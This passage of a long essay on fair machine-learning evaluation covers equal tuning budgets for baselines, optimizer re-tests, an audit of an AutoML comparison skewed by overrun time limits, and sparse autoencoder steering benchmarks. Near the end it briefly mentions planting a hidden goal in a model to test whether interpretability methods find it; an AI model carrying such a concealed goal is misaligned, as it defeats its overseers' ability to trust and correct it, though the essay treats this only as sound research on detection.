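The main objection to train-before-test is that most people use a model as the company supplies it. If one developer has taught its model mathematics and another has not, a student who wants help with mathematics should choose the first model, even if the other could have caught up after training on 600,000 examples.

This objection is strong when the practice taught the model something users need, as it probably did for GSM8K. It is weaker for MMLU. Few people give a chatbot lettered options, so an advantage in handling them is worth little even in a model used as shipped, yet direct testing would still reward it. A tester who wants to know what users will get therefore has to check that the test resembles users' work, as well as testing the model unmodified.

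A company that plans to adapt a model may reject the best candidate if it looks only at scores from before the adaptation. On the test of clinical diagnosis, Wang and Heckel raised the accuracy of Gemma-3-1B from 21.9% to 42.3% and that of MedGemma-3-4B from 69.4% to 86%. A hospital that installed either model without further training should expect accuracy closer to the lower figure, but one that could adapt the model would also want to know the higher figure. However, the test gave the models all the relevant information at once, which a doctor rarely has.

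Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt accept this distinction and recommend train-before-test in addition to direct testing. Evaluators face a similar choice with harnesses. A shared harness makes models easier to compare, but customers may never use it. Testing each model in its developer's own product is closer to what customers buy, but it cannot separate the model's contribution from the harness's.

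| Procedure | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Test each product as its developer supplies it | What can a customer get now? |
| Put every model in one harness | Which model works best in this harness? |
| Put every model in every harness | How much of the difference comes from the model, the harness or the combination? |
| Give each system the same budget | Which system achieves most for the money? |
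| Train before testing | Which model would do best after practice on this kind of task? |
| Align at test time | What can a model do once it is familiar with the test, if no training set exists? |

Even for a single model, the right procedure can depend on the claim being tested. Suppose a team fine-tunes a model and its mathematics score rises by 27 points. A company deciding whether to offer that model can count the whole gain if its customers' problems resemble the test and both scores came from the same set-up. If the team claims to have found a better way to teach reasoning, it also has to show that the gain remains when the original model gets the same chance to learn the task.

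## Giving a new method and its rivals the same chance

The first published test of a new method usually comes from its inventors, who also run the baseline. They know their own method far better, because during development they tried dozens of configurations (combinations of settings, such as the learning rate) and fixed the failures they saw. They may then run the baseline with default settings, or with settings copied from an older paper. This can happen without any dishonesty. If their own method scores badly, they suspect a bad setting and keep searching, but they expect the baseline to score badly, and improving it would make their paper harder to publish.

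### Fifty tries against five

Suppose two methods are identical in everything but name. Configurations of either one score 70 on average, with a standard deviation of 2, and the scores follow a normal curve. A team tries k configurations and reports the best. Its expected score is

$$E[\text{best of } k] = 70 + 2\,m_k$$

where m_k is the average height of the largest of k draws, in standard deviations. It is 1.16 for five draws and 2.25 for 50. A team that tries 50 configurations of its own method and five of the baseline should therefore report about 74.5 against 72.3, a lead of 2.2 points for a method that is no better.

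A private test set does not protect against this. When a developer picks the luckiest of many equally good variants, its score drops on fresh questions. Here the configurations may differ in quality, in which case the new method would score about 74.5 on fresh questions too. The comparison is still misleading, because 45 more tries would have brought the baseline to the same level.

Trying more configurations brings smaller and smaller gains. Going from one to five adds 2.3 points, while going from 50 to 100 adds only 0.5. The distortion is therefore worst when the baseline gets hardly any tuning.

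### How to even the odds

*Best Practices for Empirical Meta-Algorithmic Research* (Eimer, Schäpermeier and colleagues, 2025) presents guidelines from COSEAL, a research network that studies how to select and configure algorithms. The guidelines advise giving every method the same configuration budget. Researchers who tune their own method at length, by hand or automatically, should tune the baseline just as thoroughly. The guidelines also warn against setting out to prove that "our method outperforms all baselines", because the claim is too vague to test. A good hypothesis specifies where, how and why the method should work.

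To give methods an equal tuning budget, a team fixes the settings to search and the number of trials, runs a separate search for each method on validation data, and then compares the methods at their best settings. *Backpropagated Output Momentum* (2026) does this with optimizers, the rules that decide how training changes a model's parameters. The new optimizer and AdamW, the usual choice for language models, each got ten evaluations on the same grid, with the same rule for refining the search. At the largest of the three model sizes tuned this way, both searches led to the same learning rate. The new optimizer finished with a lower loss (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) at all three sizes, by 0.0081, 0.0547 and 0.0044.

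A single budget can hide how the result depends on the budget. Teja S, Mai and colleagues (2020), in *Optimizer Benchmarking Needs to Account for Hyperparameter Tuning*, proposed reporting the "expected quality at budget" instead:

1. Draw many random configurations of a method, train with each and record the validation scores.
2. Draw B of the recorded scores at random and keep the best.
3. Repeat the second step many times and average the results.

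There is also a shortcut that avoids the repetition. Sort the N recorded scores from worst to best as v₁ to v_N. The chance that all B draws fall among the lowest i scores is (i/N)^B, so the expected best is

$$\sum_{i=1}^{N} v_i\left[\left(\frac{i}{N}\right)^{B} - \left(\frac{i-1}{N}\right)^{B}\right]$$

A "spiky" method might score 80 in one of its 20 configurations and 65 in the rest, while a "steady" method might score 72 in half its configurations and 68 in the other half.

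| Trials | Spiky method | Steady method |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65.8 | 70.0 |
| 5 | 68.4 | 71.9 |
| 50 | 78.8 | 72.0 |

The steady method is better for anyone who can run at most 12 trials, and the spiky one is better from 13 on. Reporting only the best score found would hide this from a user who can run only a few trials. On nine varied tasks, Teja S and colleagues found that the most reliable option was Adam, the predecessor of AdamW, with only its learning rate tuned, even when many trials were allowed.

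Giving each method the same number of trials is unfair if one method's trials take twice as long, so a team can give each the same amount of computing instead. Eimer and colleagues suggest comparing a more sophisticated search algorithm with random search given two, four or ten times the resources, to test whether the algorithm is better than just using more computing. The right resource to equalise depends on the claim. *OmniOpt* (2026), a benchmark of optimizers, reports time per step, memory use and sensitivity to the learning rate alongside the quality of the trained model, because an optimizer can do well on one of these and badly on another.

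Results also vary with the random seed, which determines a network's starting parameters and often the order of its training data. If each method's scores vary between seeds with a standard deviation of s, and a team runs each method n times, the standard error of the difference between the two averages is s√(2/n). When s is one point, the standard error is 1.4 points with one run of each method and 0.6 points with five. The final runs should use new seeds, because the search may have picked a configuration that scored well due to a lucky seed.

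When a new method wins a fair comparison, researchers still need to find out which part of it produced the gain. They can remove one component at a time or add it to the baseline. *MONA* (2026) introduces an optimizer that adds an acceleration term to Muon, a recent rival of AdamW, and the paper also tests AdamW with the term added. MONA reached the lowest loss, followed by Muon, accelerated AdamW and plain AdamW. The term therefore helped both optimizers, but switching from AdamW to Muon helped more than adding the term to AdamW. However, all four ran under identical settings, which may not suit them equally.

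### What an equal budget leaves out

Weight decay is a setting that pulls a model's parameters towards zero during training. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) found that the best weight decay was about 0.1 for the optimizer AdamW but about 0.6 for Lion, a similar optimizer. Suppose a tester gives each optimizer 50 trials with weight decays between 0.01 and 0.3. That range includes AdamW's best value but not Lion's, so even unlimited trials would not find the best value for Lion.

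Testers choose such ranges because years of experience with AdamW have taught them where good values lie. That experience amounts to thousands of extra trials for AdamW that the comparison doesn't count. The inventors of a new method also have uncounted trials, from all the configurations they tried before the official comparison began. *Navigating LLM Valley* (2026), a survey of optimizers, warns against comparing a tuned new method with default AdamW and against running the new method with AdamW's settings. It lists nine items to tune for a strong AdamW baseline, from the learning rate to numerical precision.

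A method with six settings also has a much larger space to search than a method with two, so the same 50 trials cover it more thinly. This is a real drawback of the method for a user who can run only a few trials, but it hinders a scientist who wants a fair measure of what the method can achieve at its best.

Teja S and colleagues deal with the problem by defining an optimizer as both the rule for updating parameters and a probability distribution over its settings. Designers would publish both, so a badly chosen range of settings would be a fault of the method rather than the tester. This definition is sensible for anyone choosing an optimizer to use now. But designers rarely publish such distributions, so the team had to estimate them for existing optimizers, which leaves some of the choice with the tester.

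### Gains that shrank on a second look

Teja S and colleagues (2020) cited four studies in which better tuning explained advances that researchers had credited to new models. Brigato, Barz and colleagues gave a clear later example in *Tune It or Don't Use It* (2021), which re-tested eight specialised methods, published between 2017 and 2021, for training image classifiers on very little data. Many of the original papers had compared their methods with a standard classifier at default settings. On one test with 500 training images, that classifier reached about 46% accuracy with typical defaults and about 58% with the best settings.

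The team tuned every method separately on six datasets, which included birds, satellite images, skin lesions and medieval handwriting. Each search had 100 or 250 trials, depending on the dataset. The standard classifier, with its learning rate, weight decay and batch size tuned, beat seven of the eight specialised methods and performed about as well as the eighth. (The batch size is the amount of data the model processes before each update.)

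Re-tests can also put a method at a disadvantage. Brigato and colleagues could not work out one method's special loss functions from its paper, so they tested only its network design. The specialised methods also had extra settings to tune within the same number of trials. These problems make the results for individual methods less reliable, but they do not explain the 12 points that the standard classifier gained from tuning.

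In 2019, the designers of the LAMB optimizer reported that it beat Adam when training the language model BERT with batches of 16,384 examples or more. *A Large Batch Optimizer Reality Check* (2021) tuned Adam separately for each phase of training. With batches of 32,768, Adam then reached a lower loss than LAMB, 1.277 against 1.342.

### How much faster are the new optimizers?

Pretraining is the most expensive stage of building a language model, so an optimizer that halved its cost would be very valuable. Several papers from 2024 and 2025 claimed that new optimizers trained models 1.4 to 2 times as fast as AdamW, but most developers of large models kept using AdamW.

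Wen and colleagues tested ten rivals to the optimizer AdamW on models with 0.1 to 1.2 billion parameters. They began with the AdamW baseline, whose settings several earlier papers had taken from the published recipe for GPT-3. For a model of about 100 million parameters, changing only the learning rate in that recipe made AdamW up to twice as fast. A rival tested against the untuned recipe could therefore have appeared to double training speed without being any better than tuned AdamW.

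To tune each optimizer, the team changed one setting at a time, tried every value on a grid, and kept a change if it lowered the loss by more than 0.003. They repeated this until no change met that threshold. For larger models they re-tuned only the settings whose best values had shifted with scale, and for the largest they extrapolated those values. They measured speed by the amount of training text needed to reach a given loss. If an optimizer reaches the same loss on 10 billion tokens as AdamW would on 13 billion, its speedup is 1.3.

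No rival exceeded 1.4, and the advantage shrank to about 1.1 at 1.2 billion parameters. At that size, AdamW and Muon also did about equally well on ten benchmarks, averaging 67.15% and 66.98%. The team extrapolated that Muon would fall slightly behind AdamW at 7 billion parameters.

Comparisons made partway through training were unreliable because the optimizers' loss curves could cross several times before the end. Even careful researchers could make unfair comparisons. The designers of the Sophia optimizer had tuned AdamW's learning rate, but their software did not fully shuffle the training data, which greatly lowered the best learning rate for AdamW. With proper shuffling, Sophia had no significant advantage on models below half a billion parameters.

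In a second re-test published the same month, *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Semenov, Pagliardini and Jaggi (2025) trained 2,900 models, using about 30,000 hours of processor time. On small models, they found that AdamW narrowed the gap with some of its rivals in longer runs, whereas Wen and colleagues had found that the fastest rivals' advantage grew with more training data. The two teams also ranked the rivals differently. AdEMAMix and MARS performed best in Semenov and colleagues' tests at 720 million parameters, but Muon had beaten MARS in the other study.

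Wen and colleagues attribute most of the disagreement to batch size. Semenov and colleagues did their most thorough tuning with batches of up to about 0.1 million tokens, while Wen and colleagues used at least 0.4 million. Small batches make each update noisier, which favours optimizers designed to average out noise. In their larger experiments, Semenov and colleagues also used lower learning rates, some carried over from smaller models. This explanation is preliminary and comes from one side of the disagreement, but it fits Semenov and colleagues' own finding that MARS did poorly with their smallest batches and improved greatly with larger ones.

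Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*, challenged the finding that the advantage fades as models grow. Nobody can afford to tune a very large model thoroughly, so researchers tune a small one and follow a rule for adjusting its settings. Small mistakes in that rule matter a great deal. If the loss L falls with computing C as C^(−α), then

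$$\frac{dC}{C} = -\frac{1}{\alpha}\,\frac{dL}{L}$$

With α = 0.05, a loss only 2% too high looks like a 40% difference in compute, which is enough to hide the whole advantage of a good optimizer.

Qiu and colleagues worked out how the learning rate should change with model size for each optimizer, and found that weight decay should be inversely proportional to a model's width. With these rules, Muon and two related optimizers stayed about 1.4 times as efficient as AdamW from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters. When the team instead scaled Muon's settings by a rule that works well for AdamW, Muon was less than 1.1 times as efficient as AdamW at 1.4 billion parameters. An evaluator who did the same would have concluded that Muon's benefit disappears in large models.

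This may explain part of the fading that Wen and colleagues saw. They re-tuned only Muon's learning rate as their models grew, because a single weight decay had been good enough at the smaller sizes. But the two studies differed in their data and batch sizes, and Qiu and colleagues tuned extensively only on the smallest model. On the larger ones, they checked the chosen settings by doubling and halving them, which never improved the results.

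Later work also casts doubt on the pessimistic extrapolation, at least for improved versions of Muon. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* (2026) reports a variant with a speedup of 20 to 30% at 1.2 billion parameters, compared with about 10% for Muon with ordinary weight decay. The variant's speedup grew with longer training. The variant also beat AdamW at 8 billion parameters, but that result is weaker evidence because researchers chose the settings for both runs by hand.

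The re-tests have discredited the claims of doubled speed, and the remaining dispute is over gains of roughly 10 to 40%. Even 10% is worth having for a company that spends heavily on pretraining, but tuning one of the methods badly can easily create or hide a gain of that size.

### A 60-second limit that lasted two minutes

AutoML programs automatically search for a model that predicts well from a table of data. In *Winning by Peeking*, Zhang and Zhao (2026) audited a comparison that had made their own program, Orcetra, look excellent. Orcetra, a simple random search, had competed with two established programs, AutoGluon and FLAML, with 60 seconds for each program on each of 513 datasets. It won on 57.1% of them. In a statistical test, the probability of such a lopsided record against FLAML arising by chance was about 1 in 10⁴⁵.

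The three programs did not use the same amount of time. Orcetra checked the elapsed time before it started training each model but never interrupted training. Its median time was 120 seconds, compared with 70 for FLAML and 62 for AutoGluon. The tests also ran four at a time on one machine. When the tests competed for processors, FLAML and AutoGluon kept roughly to their time limits and tried fewer models, while Orcetra took longer. Orcetra also used test scores to pick its best model, which the other two did not do.

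Zhang and Zhao re-ran 143 of the datasets with an external time limit, an equal share of the machine for each program, and a separate validation set for choosing models:

| Share of datasets won | Orcetra | AutoGluon | FLAML | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original rules | 59.4% | 19.6% | 11.2% | 9.8% |
| Corrected rules | 34.3% | 27.3% | 28.0% | 10.5% |

Orcetra's remaining lead over either rival was small enough to be due to chance. To separate the causes, the researchers scored the same searches under both selection rules on 104 datasets. Choosing models by their test scores added 4.8 percentage points, and the researchers attribute most of the rest to unequal computing.

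That explanation doesn't fully account for an earlier 30-second comparison, which ran one dataset at a time. Orcetra and FLAML took almost the same median time, but Orcetra still won on 78.4% of datasets. Unequal time can't explain most of that margin, and 4.8 points seems too little to account for it. Zhang and Zhao re-ran only the 60-second comparison, so the cause of the earlier margin remains unclear.

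The audit also found that one apparent improvement in Orcetra was not real. After the researchers added a feature, Orcetra's wins on one group of 131 datasets rose from 70 to 91. But the feature had not produced the winning model on any of them, and Orcetra's scores were unchanged on 117. The machine had been busier during the second run, so the competing programs completed fewer trials and scored worse. Zhang and Zhao recommend reporting the time each program actually used and the number of models it tried, and re-running all the programs whenever one of them changes.

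### Prompting against sparse autoencoders

A language model's internal activity is a long list of numbers that people can't easily interpret. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that represents this activity as a combination of many "features", only a few of which are active at once. Some features seem to correspond to recognisable concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. Researchers hoped to use these features to understand models, and to steer them by strengthening a feature while the model writes.

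*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared this technique with simpler ones on 500 concepts and two sizes of Google's Gemma 2 model. In the steering test, the model had to follow an ordinary instruction while working a given concept into its answer. Another language model rated each answer from 0 to 2 on how well it included the concept, how well it followed the instruction, and how fluent it was. The final score was the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so a zero on any one gave zero overall. In a separate detection test, methods had to recognise which passages contained a concept, with guessing scoring 0.5 and perfect detection scoring 1.

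| Method | Steering | Detection |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting (asking for the concept in words) | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| LoRA (a low-cost form of fine-tuning) | 0.615 | not tested |
| ReFT-r1 (the team's own method) | 0.543 | 0.938 |
| Difference in means | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.165 | 0.695 |
| Sparse autoencoder, feature chosen with labelled examples | 0.157 | 0.917 |
| Counting words | not tested | 0.914 |

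Difference in means takes the model's average activity on passages with the concept and subtracts its average activity on passages without it. Like several other methods here, it learned from 144 examples per concept, while the plain sparse autoencoder had none. When the researchers used those examples to pick a better feature from the autoencoder, it almost closed the gap in detection but did not improve at steering. Counting words did nearly as well at detection as any method that used the model's internal activity, which suggests that the detection test required little insight into how the model works.

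Wu and colleagues tuned each method separately, choosing the steering strength on half of the instructions and scoring it on the other half. They acknowledge that the autoencoders had one handicap, which is that the concepts came from labels another program had written for the features, and these labels are often shallow. If a label is wrong, strengthening the feature steers the model towards something other than the concept being tested.

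Critics of the result focused on how the testers had chosen the features. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering – If You Select the Right Features*, closed most of the gap by choosing features for their effect on what the model writes, instead of the usual practice of choosing them by the texts that activate them. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, labelled features by matching them with tags, such as "baseball", that users had put on Stack Exchange posts. Their autoencoders scored about the same as LoRA had in *AxBench*, but still lower than prompting.

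However, Jørgensen and Hansen took the LoRA score from the original study, which used different concepts. Prompting improved on their simpler labels, so LoRA might also have improved if they had re-run it. They also say that Wu and colleagues used one steering strength for all features, but *AxBench* describes choosing the strength separately for each concept. Their result is good evidence that the original test underrated sparse autoencoders, but weaker evidence that the autoencoders now match fine-tuning.

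### Choosing a rival for a method meant to explain

A paper that offers sparse autoencoders as a tool for control has to compare them with prompting, which works and takes little effort. Jørgensen and Hansen say that prompting can seem an unfair baseline because the developer has already trained the model to follow instructions, an enormous amount of tuning that the comparison leaves out. But that doesn't matter to someone who only wants the model to talk about baseball.

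But many researchers build sparse autoencoders to explain what happens inside the model, which prompting doesn't do. Scoring lower than prompting doesn't refute the claim that a sparse autoencoder provides such an explanation. Still, a method's inventors can't use its explanations to excuse a low score unless they also test those explanations against a rival that could show they are uninformative.

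In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) compared fully trained autoencoders with rivals that could not learn meaningful features in the usual way, because part of each was fixed at random values. The partly random versions scored about as well: 0.87 against 0.90 for interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 at detecting concepts from a few features, and 0.73 against 0.72 at editing the model's behaviour. Either full training adds little, or the usual measures can't detect what it adds. The researchers conclude that the measures are not good enough to show that an autoencoder has learned meaningful features.

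*Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) compared trained autoencoders with untrained ones and with random activity on two sets of labelled images. Only some of the measures, including new ones the paper introduced, clearly distinguished the trained autoencoders from the other two. A high interpretability score therefore means little unless someone has checked what a random system would score.

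Ordinary baselines also need to be strong when the claim is about performance. The survey *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) describes a study in which classifiers built on autoencoder features seemed to beat those built on the model's raw activity. Part of the advantage disappeared when the researchers let the baseline combine information from the whole text, as the autoencoder classifiers already did.

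Sparse autoencoders could also be used to find concepts that nobody thought to look for. A 2025 paper, *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, argues that the negative results all concern concepts named beforehand. Someone checking a model for hidden biases may not know what to name, and can't write a prompt for a concept they haven't thought of. This is a reasonable defence, but it calls for a different comparison. One fair trial would give two teams of auditors the same model and the same number of hours, let only one team use sparse autoencoders, and count the real problems each team finds. The other team would need equally good tools and as much practice with them.

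## Should evaluations favour new approaches?

Even with an equal tuning budget, an established method benefits from the work researchers did with it before the test began. They have found good settings for it, written fast software and grown used to datasets on which it does well. In *Position: There Are Futures That Benchmark-Driven AI Cannot See*, Lotfi, Iranmanesh and colleagues, including Koyejo (2026), argue that a test with equal conditions therefore favours established methods. The inventors of a new method have to introduce their idea while also beating its rivals on tests and software that suit the rivals.

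Lotfi and colleagues want conferences and funders to support more ideas that score badly now, though none of their proposals would add points to a new method's score. Their reason is that an idea can prove useful for a purpose its inventor never considered. Biologists call this exaptation when it happens to a trait, as when bones from the jaw became part of the middle ear in early mammals. Backpropagation, the procedure by which most neural networks learn, has a similar history. Its mathematical core appeared in a 1970 master's thesis on rounding errors that did not mention neural networks. Lotfi and colleagues say that judging research mainly on benchmark scores imposes an "exaptation tax", because fewer low-scoring ideas survive until somebody finds a new use for them.

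### Three ideas that had to wait

Their best-known example is the long short-term memory network (LSTM), a neural network for sequences such as speech. Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber published it in 1997. Most of the field was then turning to support vector machines, which appeared stronger on benchmarks, and few people cited the LSTM paper for a decade. LSTMs later powered widely used voice assistants. They also sustained the line of work that led to the transformer, the design behind today's language models.

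This shows that a low score is weak evidence about how a method will perform years later, with more data and faster machines, but not that the tests of 2003 were unfair. Somebody who needed a working classifier that year was probably right to choose a support vector machine, and Lotfi and colleagues themselves call the field's shift "locally rational".

Machine translation fits their argument better. Researchers had tried neural networks for translation by 1997, but statistical systems dominated until about 2014, and both the benchmarks and the engineering tools of those years favoured them. But the paper attributes the eventual breakthrough to more computing power, more data and better training methods. More lenient reviewers could not have supplied those, although they might have kept more people working on the problem. Once neural systems became competitive, their benchmark scores showed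 it.

The third case is the generative adversarial network, introduced in 2014, in which one network produces images and another is trained to tell them from real ones. The inventors wrote that they did not claim to beat existing methods. One reviewer thought the paper might not be strong enough, but the conference accepted it, and it became one of the most cited works in machine learning. Lotfi and colleagues conclude that benchmark scores could not capture the paper's main contribution. That seems right, but the case also counts against their argument, because reviewers working under the ordinary rules accepted a paper that had not shown better results than existing methods.

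All three ideas eventually succeeded, which is why people remember them. To find out whether low-scoring ideas in general deserve more support, someone would have to sample the ideas that scored badly in 2003 and count how many led nowhere, but Lotfi and colleagues have no such sample.

### Luck in hardware and in the choice of tasks

Whether a method succeeds can also depend on the available hardware and software. In *The Hardware Lottery*, Hooker (2020) uses the title phrase for cases where an idea wins because it suits them, even if other ideas are as good or better. Researchers had most of the parts of deep neural networks by 1989. But these networks need enormous numbers of matrix multiplications, which ordinary processors handled badly because data had to pass one piece at a time between memory and processor. Graphics chips, built for video games and animation, do many simple calculations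 at once. In 2012 a Google project used 16,000 ordinary processor cores to train a network that recognised cats. A year later, according to Hooker, another team did the same task with two cores and four graphics chips.

Software had a similar effect. Until the mid-1990s, most AI students had to learn LISP or Prolog, two programming languages well suited to logical rules. Researchers who preferred neural networks found both awkward and mostly used lower-level languages.

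Hooker's recent example is the capsule network, an image classifier meant to better handle rotated objects and how parts make up a whole. It runs reasonably well on ordinary processors but very slowly on chips specialised for matrix multiplication. A new chip takes two or three years to develop and typically costs $30 million to $80 million, so manufacturers design for methods that already have paying users. The next generation of chips then suits those methods even better. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) extends the worry to language models, where hardware tuned for transformers may lead researchers to neglect text diffusion, which produces a passage by refining it over several steps. The paper also notes that the field moves faster when people concentrate on what already runs well.

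Hooker concedes that it is hard to know whether an idea would have succeeded on other hardware. Researchers also have some influence over hardware. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) advises them to write algorithms for chips still in development, which gives manufacturers a reason to build those chips.

An evaluator can allow for some of this by counting operations as well as training time. Suppose a capsule network takes ten times as long to train as its rival but needs no more operations. It is a poor choice for anyone training on today's chips, but a funder deciding whether the idea deserves more work should care more about the number of operations.

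The choice of tasks is another source of luck. In *The Benchmark Lottery*, Dehghani, Tay and colleagues (2021) ranked more than 55 language models on every possible set of four tasks from the eight in SuperGLUE, a language-understanding test. Across the 70 sets, six different models came first. On Long Range Arena, a test of models that handle long inputs, the overall winner did not come first in any of the five single-task rankings the paper gives. These results are consistent with the evidence that rankings carry over from ImageNet to other image datasets, because those datasets all pose the same kind of task.

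Dehghani and colleagues also see a bias towards transformers. Seven of the eight tasks in GLUE, the predecessor of SuperGLUE, require a system to relate two or more pieces of text, and transformers have a built-in mechanism for this. If GLUE had used other, equally practical tasks, researchers might have put more effort into convolutional networks for text. Reviewers strengthen the bias by asking for results on whichever test is standard. The longer a test is in use, the more tricks its regular users find. Many researchers also start from the trained parameters of earlier winners, which a team with a new kind of model usually can't do.

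The SuperGLUE experiment is good evidence that first place can depend on the choice of tasks. It is weaker evidence of a bias against new methods, because a different choice could just as easily have favoured an old one. Only the argument about GLUE gives a reason to expect bias towards one or the other, and nobody has tested it by repeating the field's development with other tasks.

### The case for open competition

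The statistician David Donoho gives almost the opposite account of how the field advances. Donoho (2023), in *Data Science at the Singularity*, attributes its speed to "frictionless reproducibility", which combines three practices:

- Researchers share their data.
- They share code that others can rerun exactly.
- They compete on a defined task with a public score.

He argues that progress is slower if any of the three is missing. In the $1 million Netflix contest, competitors had common data and a common score but generally did not share code, so they could not build on one another's work. Researchers who share data and code without a contest have no single number that everybody wants to improve. With all three, a scientist can repeat another group's experiment within minutes of hearing about it, change one thing and publish the result.

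Friction makes research in other fields hard to reproduce. *Naturalistic Computational Cognitive Science* (2025), which recommends Donoho's practices to psychologists, cites a large check in which 38% of shared code was unusable and only 31% of analyses could be reproduced.

Open competition can also help newcomers. An unknown student can download the best existing system, beat it and let anybody check the result, without first persuading senior researchers that the idea is promising. But the same openness helps other researchers refine the established method faster, so the net effect on a new method is unclear.

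Donoho also concedes that other designs, cheaper to run and easier to explain, could have matched AlexNet's leap in the 2012 ImageNet contest. If somebody had entered one, it might have attracted the money and talent instead and improved year after year. He concludes that the practices deserve the credit, whichever method benefits from them. But his opponents can use the same claim, because if it is true, AlexNet's win was poor evidence that deep learning had more potential than its rivals. Donoho presents the claim as his own opinion, and nobody can test whether another method would have gone as far.

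In a commentary responding to Donoho, Benjamin Recht, who co-wrote the 2019 re-test of ImageNet, compared machine learning to "a massively parallel genetic algorithm" that concentrates on goals where hill-climbing is possible and ignores the rest. Lotfi and colleagues quote the remark as a criticism, but Recht mostly defends the system. *Metascience of pull requests* (Recht, 2025) calls frictionless reproducibility the primary driver of progress in machine learning. Recht opposes most proposed rules for researchers and advocates only stronger norms of openness about code, data and models, because other people can then try a method and decide for themselves.

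This openness would also let outsiders supply the tuning that a new method lacks. AI agents like those Zhong and colleagues tested could do some of that work cheaply, since they are good at routine engineering, and much of the work an established method inherits is of that sort. An evaluator could give the new method and the established one an agent run each. If the new method gained more, its original score had probably suffered from a lack of routine work. Zhong and colleagues did not test this use of agents, and it could not make up for hardware that suits only the older method.

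### Goals that are hard to score

Lotfi and colleagues think benchmark culture does the most harm in research on alignment (making AI systems act in accordance with human values) and interpretability (making their workings understandable). For most of the field's history, AI researchers asked whether machines could behave intelligently. Whether a photograph contains a bird doesn't depend on who is judging, and the rules of Go are fixed in advance. Researchers now also ask whether systems are aligned, interpretable and safe, and to answer those questions they must first agree on what success means.

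Researchers may be unable to agree on even narrow terms. Alexandra Chouldechova showed in 2017 that several reasonable criteria for a fair prediction cannot all hold at once, so anyone who builds a fairness benchmark has to choose among them. Researchers currently measure alignment with proxies, such as how often a model refuses harmful requests. Over decades, they gained some confidence that higher capability scores meant real progress, but nobody has yet established the same for these proxies. If the field settles on them too early, it may discard a method whose value would show up only on a better measure that doesn't exist yet. Philosophers and political scientists, who have long studied contested values, also produce little work that can be scored on a leaderboard.

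One objection is that alignment needs stricter measurement. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, succeeded because researchers could evaluate it. Lotfi and colleagues agree that the field needs metrics, but they oppose making a metric the main way of choosing research before anyone has checked what it measures.

Recent work on sparse autoencoders supports them on this point. Partly random versions scored about as well as fully trained ones, so a leaderboard based on those measures would have rewarded methods that explained little. But the result is also a reason to be wary of leniency, because if the available measures can't distinguish a good explanation from a bad one, reviewers at a protected venue may not be able to either.

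The argument is also too broad, because some questions about safety have definite answers. For example, an experimenter can plant a hidden goal in a model and see whether an interpretability method finds it. Failing that test would be a good reason to doubt the method, however new it was, though passing it would not prove that a system is aligned.

### What reviewers and funders could change

The first proposal is that conferences choose papers by parallel criteria, with a separate ranking for each criterion. Reviewers usually merge several criteria into one ranking. If they average the scores, a paper with 9 out of 10 for novelty and 3 for performance ranks below one with 7 for each, because its average is only 6. Under parallel criteria, the conference would accept the top papers for novelty and the top papers for performance, so the first paper could get in. Lotfi and colleagues would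 also treat strong disagreement among reviewers as a possible sign that a paper challenges common assumptions. Reviewers disagree about muddled papers too, so disagreement could only be a reason for a closer look.

They also propose partial lotteries. After rejecting papers below a basic standard, a conference would choose partly at random among those that reviewers rate about equally. If 80 such papers competed for 40 places, each would have an even chance. Busy reviewers tend to rely on whatever is easiest to check, such as a benchmark result, and when many do this, their mistakes share the same bias. A lottery removes that bias from the closest decisions. This is the mildest of the proposals because it gives no preference to novelty.

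Protected venues and long-term funding would go further by letting researchers work to different standards of progress and publish incomplete results. Researchers may need this freedom because a new approach can require a new architecture, new training methods and new tests before any single part produces a gain. The work would still have to be excellent by some standard, such as rigour or clarity. The protection would have a time limit, and funders would check afterwards what the work had produced.

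The obvious objection is that benchmarks have worked. They guided the development of GPT-4 and of AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. In *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, even Moritz Hardt calls their success in driving progress undeniable, though he finds the scientific case for them much less clear. Lotfi and colleagues reply that competition also needed approaches to select from. Neural networks were available in 2012 only because a few researchers had kept working on them through two "AI winters", when enthusiasm and funding dried up.

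That is a fair reply, but those researchers managed without the proposed protections. The paper acknowledges that the looser system before shared benchmarks had its own drawbacks. Researchers had no agreed way to settle disputes, which contributed to repeated cycles of hype and disappointment.

Critics can also say that the theory is impossible to refute, since nobody can observe the ideas that benchmark culture suppressed. Lotfi and colleagues compare their position to conservation biology, where people protect biodiversity without knowing which species will turn out to matter. They add that the narrowing is observable, citing Klinger and colleagues, who found that the range of topics in AI research had stagnated. They admit that computing costs and the structure of the industry also contributed.

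Funders can use the comparison to justify supporting some variety, but not to decide how much. The paper's closing argument has the same weakness. According to the paper, the harm is "some inefficiency" if its recommendations are wrong, whereas if they are right, the field may be discarding what it most needs. Supporters of almost any neglected idea could make this argument, so it can't help a funder choose among such ideas.

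The hardest objection to answer is that leniency protects failures. Lotfi and colleagues admit that they cannot tell a neglected masterpiece from work that people rightly ignore, and they rely on the time limit to contain the damage. But the LSTM took a decade to gain recognition, and neural translation took about 17 years to prevail. A limit short enough to end most bad projects early would have ended both. Funders could renew support for small groups at low cost, but each time they would have to judge the idea's promise without good scores.

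Wealthy companies already give some researchers this kind of freedom. The paper argues that the proposals are still needed because relying on those companies would let them decide which questions get explored, and they may neglect safety questions whose answers would benefit everyone.

### Working on an idea without accepting it

Philosophers of science faced this problem long before AI researchers did. *Criticism and the Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes* (Lakatos, 1968) judges whole research programmes, each a series of theories that share central assumptions. Researchers protect those assumptions from early refutation and revise the details around them. A programme is progressive while the revisions lead to successful new predictions, and degenerating when they only explain away failures.

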